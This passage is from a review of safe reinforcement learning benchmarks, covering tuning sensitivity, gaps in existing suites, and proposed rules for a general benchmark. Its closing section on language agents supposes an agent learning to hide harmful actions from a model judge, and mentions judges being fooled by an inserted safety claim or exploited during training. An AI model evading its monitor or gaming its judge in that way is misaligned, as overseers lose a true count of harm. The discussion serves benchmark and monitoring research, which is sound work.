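| PPOLag | 25.3 | 81.2 |
| PPOPID | 31.4 | 81.4 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 |
| FOCOPS (has no clip) | 50.3 | – |

Changing one setting unrelated to safety roughly tripled PPOLag's reward and moved all three methods past FOCOPS. FOCOPS also improved with a different setting and 500 million steps, reaching 71.2, but remained below the other three. Its wins on Point Push may therefore reflect the settings more than how it handles constraints.

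The cost changed much less. PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the limit on Point Goal and Point Push in all but one configuration. Conclusions about whether these methods end up safe are therefore more reliable than conclusions about which earns the most reward. PPOSauté was an exception, because one setting determined whether it exceeded the limit or stayed safe but earned almost no reward.

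PPOSauté's only win also looks doubtful. In the main comparison, it earned an average reward of 176.6 over ten seeds on the easiest level of Reacher Reach. In the tuning experiments, it earned 24.8 over three seeds, although the paper lists the same settings and number of steps. The seeds may explain this gap, but it is large enough that the experiments may have differed in some other way.

In 2019, Ray and colleagues warned readers not to treat their hand-tuned Safety Gym results as the best each method could do, and the CRAX experiments show how much that warning matters. CPO's poor result in Safety Gym, for instance, comes from a version without the learned failure predictor that Achiam and colleagues used in their original experiments.

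### What the suites leave out

The suites mostly cover robots, games and planning problems. None of them includes false medical advice or psychologically harmful recommendations, two of the examples Ray and colleagues used to introduce Safety Gym. None includes language-model agents that run commands on real computers, the kind of agent involved in the 2026 incidents. Safety Gym's closest equivalent to people is its moving gremlins, which do not get startled, change their plans or get hurt.

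Most suites also use the same safety requirement, a limit on expected total cost. Tomilin and colleagues list this as a limitation of CRAX, along with its lack of model-based and multi-agent methods and its inability to simulate some kinds of collision that the physics software does not yet support. GUARD sets a stricter limit of zero, but the owner of a single turbine would want to know the chance of completing a whole training run without an accident, and none of the four suites in the first table measures that.

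Damage from accidents in these suites also doesn't carry over between episodes. A robot that falls over or crashes into a pillar starts the next episode undamaged, in a new layout. SafeLife measures lasting changes to a level, but the next level starts fresh. So an agent can have thousands of accidents and still complete its training, which would be impossible with one expensive machine.

The costs are always accurate because the simulator calculates them from the objects' true positions. On a real robot, a sensor might miss a collision or report one that never happened. A method could do well in all four suites and still fail if one cost in twenty were wrong.

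None of the four suites supplies a standard safe policy, model or set of recordings, although the strongest results for safety during learning depend on such prior knowledge. Researchers who test these methods have to provide their own, and the scores leave out any harm done while obtaining it, for example during the two million steps that Oh and colleagues used to train their fallback policy.

Changes in the task or the safety requirements have also received little attention. In 2019, Ray and colleagues recommended studying agents that move to an environment with the same task but new safety requirements, and agents that keep the same requirements but get a new task. In the second case, the agent might forget how to be safe while learning the new task. Their own experiments tested neither case. The CRAX experiments came close to the first by imposing a constraint on agents trained without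 one, but they did not test whether a safe agent would stay safe when its task changed.

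## What would a general benchmark need to include?

A benchmark combines a task suite with fixed rules for what agents start with, what researchers measure and how they compare methods. Existing suites leave many of these rules to their users, so two studies can use the same suite and still produce results that aren't comparable.

### What "general" could mean

A benchmark could be general because it covers many domains or many kinds of safety requirement, or because its results predict how safe a method will be on a new task. A company that wants to train a robot in its own warehouse mainly needs that prediction, since no benchmark will include that warehouse.

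Zhao and colleagues call a benchmark generalized if it accommodates diverse robots, tasks and safety constraints. Adding environments to a suite widens its range of domains, but it adds no new kind of requirement if every environment has the same limit on expected total cost. If the added tasks resemble the old ones, they also provide little evidence of how a method would perform on new tasks. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks in which robots avoid circles and pillars. A method that slows the robot whenever its lidar detects something nearby could do well on all 100 and still let a motor overheat, because lidar doesn't measure heat.

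Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared sets of 5, 8 and 14 environments and found that larger sets give more precise average scores. But if the tasks in a suite are similar, even a precise average is only evidence about tasks of that kind. *Can we hop in general?* (2024), which uses the simulated Hopper robot as its example, calls for more work on what benchmark environments represent.

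Researchers could test whether a benchmark predicts how methods will rank on new tasks. They would rank several methods on one group of domains, freeze every setting, and rank the methods again on held-out domains. If the two rankings disagreed, the first group would be a poor guide to new tasks, however many environments it contained.

### Prior knowledge and the interaction budget

Oh and colleagues expect their safety-filtering method to serve as a baseline for new methods in Safety-Gymnasium. But an agent that started from scratch would compare poorly with one that had a trained fallback policy, even if it learned very well from the little it had.

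A benchmark therefore needs declared levels of prior knowledge, with a separate comparison for each:

- nothing beyond the sensors, the actions and the cost limit
- recordings of earlier behaviour
- a simulator or model, with a stated limit on its error
- a safe policy or a safety filter

The organisers should supply a standard version of each kind of prior knowledge, because one team's fallback policy may be much better than another's. *SEVI* (2026), a study of a robot that learns to insert a USB plug, does something similar on a small scale by using the same demonstrations and recovery policy in every run. The score sheet should also list any harm done in obtaining the prior knowledge.

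Training lengths vary just as widely, from 5 million steps in the ActSafe camera experiments to 500 million in CRAX. Total harm and cost rate both depend on training length, so a benchmark needs a fixed interaction budget. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), every experiment lasts 500,000 steps, and each run in *SEVI* gets three hours on the real robot. The budget should include every step in the target environment, including test episodes and any steps used there to train a filter.

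With a fixed budget, however, a method can keep its harm low by never learning the task. *SafeExplorer* (2026) therefore also counts how often a robot falls before it first reaches a chosen reward. If a robot falls 300 times without reaching that reward, we know only that it would have needed at least 300 falls. The paper keeps such failed seeds in the results as unsolved and uses their falls in a lower bound, so a method can't look safe just because its worst runs are missing.

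### What to count

Many studies report little about behaviour during training. For example, all the results in *CAPSULE* (2026) come from separate evaluation episodes, ten after each update. The Safety Gym protocol of Ray and colleagues already scores both training and the final policy. *SafeExplorer* adds a test of the final policy with its recovery behaviour switched off.

Task performance and safety also need separate scores. *CORE-RL* (2026) tests the same trained agents against different criteria. In a simulated car task, an agent trained with plain PPO passed when only the task counted and failed when only safety counted. An agent trained with PPO-Lagrangian got the opposite results in one of the tests.

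A cost of 1 for every unsafe step also hides how bad each event was. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, instead give each object in a simulated household a health value that starts at 100 and falls as damage builds up. For mechanical damage, the loss at each step is

damage = Λ × max(load − threshold, 0)

where the load depends on the contact forces and Λ is how quickly the object breaks once the load exceeds its threshold. With invented values, a glass might have a threshold of 20 and a Λ of 2. A knock with a load of 45 then does 50 points of damage, and a second knock destroys the glass. A steel pan with a threshold of 200 would survive both unharmed.

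Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measure the depth of the worst violation in an episode on a scale from 0 to 1:

severity = min(1, excess over the limit ÷ (severe level − limit))

For contact between a robot and furniture, the limit is 200 newtons and the severe level is 400. A force of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and a force of 500 newtons scores 1, whereas a yes-or-no cost would be the same for both. This score doesn't measure how often violations happen, so a benchmark would also need to count them.

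For an expensive machine, damage should also carry over between episodes. A robot that breaks a wheel would have to continue with the broken wheel, pay for a repair from its budget, or end its run.

A benchmark could test several safety requirements with the same environments. Safety Gym provides only the costs and lets the designer choose the type of constraint and the limit. Researchers could use one record of costs to calculate the average, the share of bad episodes and the cost of the worst ones. But it would be unfair to train an agent to keep its average cost below 25 and then fail it for a single violation. Researchers therefore need to train each agent for the requirement they will judge it by, with separate runs for each requirement.

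Some requirements depend on the order of events, such as never entering a room before a person has left it. *JAXOLOTL* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) states tasks in linear temporal logic, a version of the language designers use to write shielding rules. The suite tests whether agents can follow instructions, but the same language can express safety rules that cannot be expressed as a total cost.

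### Varied tasks and changed conditions

GUARD and CRAX already offer a range of robot bodies, and *OopsieVerse* adds heat damage and spilled liquids. A general benchmark would also need tasks outside robotics, such as running a chemical process or a power grid, where an unsafe action may have no visible effect for several minutes.

A general benchmark should also change the conditions after training. Ray and colleagues suggest using the level 1 and level 2 versions of each Safety Gym task as pairs with different safety requirements. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) recommends adding disturbances or uncertainty during testing. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning In Non-stationary Environments* introduces three benchmark environments for agents that keep learning as conditions change, and treats even temporary violations during adaptation as unacceptable.

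Researchers should run each of these tests twice, once with a frozen policy and once with an agent that continues to learn. If the floor becomes wet, the frozen policy might incur a cost of 45 in every episode, while the learning agent might incur 90 in its first episode and 20 in each episode after its fifth. The better choice depends on how long the floor stays wet.

### Held-out tasks and the cost of tuning

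If researchers tune a method on the same tasks they report, the results show how well it can do after tuning, but not how well it will do on a new task. Tuning can also take more steps than the reported runs, as it did for PPOLag in CRAX.

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses two kinds of held-out task. It tests simulated running robots at target speeds withheld from training. In its other environments, agents train with obstacles and goals near the centre and are then tested on tasks with a different structure. The paper describes the new speeds as the easier test. A benchmark needs structurally different tasks as well, because a robot that has trained at speed limits of 1.0 and 1.2 metres per second will probably cope with 1.1.

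Researchers could tune freely on the open tasks. On a held-out task, every step spent tuning would count towards the budget, and any harm caused during tuning would count towards the total harm, as both would on a physical machine. Jordan and colleagues use a stricter standard and compare only algorithms that leave no settings for the user to choose. The 2025 survey recommends only that researchers report their search range and number of seeds, which is easier to adopt but doesn't make the comparison fair.

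### Seeds and the worst runs

Jordan and colleagues studied how many seeds a reliable comparison needs. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 classic environments to closely estimate the true averages, then drew many small samples from these runs and checked how often the usual 95 per cent confidence intervals missed those averages. They concluded that researchers should not rely on these intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per task. Reliably identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds, unless one was clearly ahead.

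A benchmark also needs many seeds to measure how often rare accidents happen. After ten training runs without a serious accident, the true chance of one could still be as high as 26 per cent per run, at 95 per cent confidence. After 100 runs without one, the upper limit is about 3 per cent.

Extra test episodes cannot replace extra training runs. For each method, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* tests ten policies, each trained from a different seed, in 1,000 episodes each. This gives 10,000 episodes but only ten independent training results, so Jackermeier and colleagues treat each trained policy as one observation. They also use the ordinary average across tasks so that poor results on difficult tasks are not discarded as outliers.

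Fast simulators make it practical to run more seeds. *JAXOLOTL* can train ten seeds of one method in under four minutes, compared with 13.4 hours for the original code. Hardware experiments can't be sped up this way. At three hours per run, testing one method 100 times on the *SEVI* robot would take 300 hours. Three hardware runs can still show that a method works on a real machine, but they provide little evidence about rare failures.

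### How much reward is safely attainable?

Ray and colleagues compared each method's return with that of plain PPO, which ignores the cost limit. This comparison doesn't show how much a safe method could still improve. In the first section's example, the best return is 20 without the cost limit and 14 within it, so a safe method that earns 12 gets 60 per cent of the unconstrained return but 86 per cent of the most it could earn safely.

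Tomilin and colleagues use the best return of any constrained method to score learning speed. That return is closer to a safe reference, but it changes whenever someone enters a better method. In small environments, researchers could calculate the best safe return exactly. In larger ones, they could train a reference policy in the simulator with a very large training budget and publish its return as a minimum estimate of what is attainable.

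The table separates what published work proposes or already does from what follows by inference from the failures above.

| Requirement | Published proposal or practice | Added by inference |
|---|---|---|
| Declared prior knowledge | Same demonstrations and recovery policy in every run (*SEVI*) | Separate levels, including the harm of obtaining the knowledge |
| Fixed budget | Fixed steps or hours (*Option Shielding*, *SEVI*) | Counting all steps in the target environment |
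| Training and final policy both scored | Ray and colleagues; *SafeExplorer* | – |
| Severe and lasting damage | Fan and colleagues; Balaji and colleagues | Damage that carries over between episodes |
| Several safety requirements | Costs separate from constraints (Ray and colleagues) | Separate training runs for each requirement |
| Varied bodies, sensors and domains | Zhao and colleagues; Tomilin and colleagues | More domains outside robotics |
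| Changed conditions | Ray and colleagues; the 2025 survey | Frozen and learning agents tested side by side |
| Held-out tasks | *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* | Tuning steps and their harm count |
| Enough seeds, worst runs reported | Jordan and colleagues; *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* | Worst training run, not only worst final policy |
| Safe reference return | Best constrained method (Tomilin and colleagues) | A reference that doesn't depend on the entrants |

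### A sample score sheet

Suppose the wheeled robot has to reach goals on a floor with danger areas and an open stairwell, where a fall would destroy the robot. The budget is 2 million steps, or 2,000 episodes, and the cost limit is 25 per episode. The best known safe return is 14. Researchers choose all settings on other tasks, then train the same learning method with 20 seeds at each of three levels of prior knowledge. All figures are invented.

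| Measure | No prior knowledge | Simulator | Safe fallback policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied at the start | Nothing | Simulator with up to 20% error in stopping distance | Policy with a return of 6 and a cost of 4 |
| Unsafe steps while obtaining it | 0 | 3,000 | 70,000 |
| Unsafe steps in training, average run | 90,000 | 24,000 | 10,000 |
| Unsafe steps in training, worst run | 160,000 | 110,000 | 14,000 |
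| Training episodes above the limit | 45% | 10% | 1% |
| Robots destroyed per run | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Final return | 12 | 13 | 9 |
| Share of best known safe return | 86% | 93% | 64% |
| Final cost | 22 | 23 | 9 |
| Runs ending above the limit | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Final cost on a wet floor | 38 | 52 | 14 |
| Final cost without the fallback policy | – | – | 70 |

A single ranking would need a formula, such as the percentage of the best safe return that an agent achieves, minus one point for every 1,000 unsafe steps in an average training run. An agent given the simulator then scores 69, one given the fallback policy scores 54, and one with no prior knowledge scores −4. If the formula also counts the harm done while obtaining the prior knowledge, the scores become 66, −16 and −4, so the agent given the fallback policy ranks below the one with no prior knowledge.

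The order changes again if several robots share the same prior knowledge. With five robots, each one's share of the earlier harm is 14,000 unsafe steps for the fallback policy and 600 for the simulator. This brings the totals per robot to 24,000 and 24,600, so the fallback policy causes slightly less harm. If a factory already has a safe controller from ordinary operation, obtaining the fallback policy causes no extra harm.

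The method is the same in all three columns, so these changes don't reflect how well it learns. In a single ranking, methods would place higher mostly because they had better starting information. Researchers should compare different methods within one column, and can read across the columns to estimate how much prior knowledge helps. Here, the simulator avoids 66,000 unsafe steps per run, but building it took 3,000 unsafe steps and using it led to one very bad run, in which it was probably wrong about the real floor.

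### Three routes to a broader benchmark

A general benchmark could extend one simulator, as GUARD and CRAX do. All methods then run with the same physics and software, and a fast simulator makes it practical to test each method with many random seeds. But the benchmark can contain only the hazards that the simulator can represent. For example, Balaji and colleagues added damage models to two household simulators, but heat and fluid damage work only in the one that tracks temperatures and liquids.

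Another option is to put a common interface over several suites. *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* did this with SafeRL-Kit, which runs safe methods through one pipeline on six benchmarks, from robot control to driving. *SafeVLA-Bench* adds safety scores to two existing suites of robot manipulation tasks without changing the tasks. It tests models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. On one of the suites, fifteen policies completed more than 90 per cent of their tasks on average but were unsafe in 18 to 28 per cent of episodes.

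This takes little extra work and can find harm that the original scores missed. Fan and colleagues also adapt the safety rules to each task. For instance, they don't penalise a robot for tilting a bottle when the task is to put it in a wine rack. But their scores cover finished policies, so researchers would have to record the same information during training to measure safe exploration. A common interface also doesn't make results from different suites comparable, and Fan and colleagues don't compare results between their two suites.

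The remaining option is to standardise the protocol and leave the tasks open. The 2025 survey takes this approach for robots that work in contact with objects, and recommends that every study report success, violations, their severity, efficiency and the variation between runs. Such a protocol could cover a real turbine as well as a simulated robot. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) supports this approach by sharing data from earlier experiments, so that researchers don't have to repeat them. If these records included the cost of every training step, researchers could later calculate measures that the original studies did not report.

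The weakness of an open protocol is that researchers can choose tasks that suit their own method. Differences between the methods' software can also remain. Jackermeier and colleagues criticise an earlier suite for relying on each method's original code, so they rewrote six methods in a shared framework.

The best option is probably a standard protocol with a small set of tasks that every study must include. These shared tasks would keep studies comparable, and each field could add tasks of its own. Most of the ten requirements are rules about what to supply, count and report, and researchers could apply them to existing suites now. Only lasting damage, a wider range of domains and some changes in conditions require much new simulation.

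### The case against a single benchmark

The most serious objection is that different harms have no common unit. On the severity scale of Fan and colleagues, a 400-newton collision and a cup tilted by 30 degrees both score 1. They state that the severe levels do not represent equal harm, but averaging the scores would treat them as equal. They take their limits from safety standards, hardware limits and similar references, which at least prevents researchers from choosing limits that favour a method. However, they set the severe level for collisions using a factor of two from a standard for contact between robots and people, although the simulated scenes contain no people.

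A benchmark can avoid this problem by reporting each harm separately and leaving the weighting to the reader. If the organisers want a total score, they can choose weights so that no method comes first only because the weights favour it. Jordan and colleagues tested such a scheme and found that it made the scores less certain. With 100 seeds, the average confidence interval was 0.183 wide, compared with 0.150 for equal weights, on scores that generally lie between 0 and 1.

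A popular benchmark also encourages people to design methods for its tasks. Even hidden tasks lose their value if researchers can submit hundreds of versions and keep the best. The organisers could slow this problem, but not end it, by limiting submissions and replacing most of the hidden tasks every year. They should keep a few old tasks so that results from different years remain comparable.

A benchmark for learning methods has a different purpose from the approval of a machine. Safety engineers might point out that each field already has its own standards for approval. A good score in a robot arena would not, and should not, persuade the operator of a gas turbine that a method is safe to use on it. The score can help the operator decide which methods are worth testing on a turbine simulator with the turbine's own limits. Fan and colleagues similarly describe their safety rate as compliance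 with the rules that apply to a task, not as certified physical safety.

Jordan and colleagues object more broadly that benchmarks show which algorithm worked well but not why. They reviewed 144 papers with experiments from a major 2022 conference and found that 131 included benchmark comparisons, but only 51 included experiments designed to explain how an algorithm works. They want such experiments to become a main form of evidence, with benchmarks used to check whether an idea also works outside a carefully controlled setting.

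The ActSafe experiment that replaced the barrier with an adjustable penalty is an example of what they recommend, because it showed that the agent needed the barrier to stay within its limit. A table of final scores could not have shown this. Their objection is weaker when testing whether one method stays within a fixed limit, because this doesn't require ranking similar methods. If a method's average cost is 5 and the limit is 25, a few dozen runs may be enough to show that it meets the limit on average. Showing that almost no run exceeds the limit takes many more.

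### Do tool-using language agents belong in the same benchmark?

Language-model agents can also do harm while they learn, as the 2026 training incidents showed. Many of the same rules would apply to benchmarks for these agents: use fixed tests that developers have not tuned for, count all harmful actions during training, and separately treat irreversible harm, such as a message sent to an outside system.

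Ranking language models and simulated robots together would be unhelpful for two reasons. A language model learns from a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so it could not enter at the level that allows no prior knowledge. Also, a simulator can calculate exactly when a robot enters a danger area, whereas assessing the harm in a written answer or a computer command often requires judgement.

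*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) uses a model to judge whether a language model's answers are safe, and checks this judge before training with it. The study fixes the judge's yes-or-no questions in advance, then sets a confidence threshold at which the judge's answers are at least 95 per cent accurate on 100 calibration examples. The study also checks whether the judge's mistakes are mainly in one direction, and whether adding a sentence that claims an answer is safe can cause an error. These precautions are sensible, but 100 examples is a small sample, since five errors in 100 answers would be compatible with a true error rate of about 11 per cent.

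Even a fairly accurate judge can give a misleading count of harmful actions when they are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and the judge detects 95 per cent of the harmful actions but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It raises about 119 alerts, of which only 19 are correct. If the agent then learns to hide some of its behaviour and takes 40 harmful actions, half of which the judge misses, the judge raises about 120 alerts, almost the same number as before, even though the agent took twice as many harmful actions.

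Language agents could therefore use the same protocol, with their own tasks and score sheet. That sheet would have to include the judge's error rates, which robot simulations don't need. People would have to measure these rates again during training because the agent's behaviour changes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* includes a stage for checking whether the model exploits the judge's mistakes, but it deals with written answers. For agents that run commands, someone would also have to check what happened on the computers.
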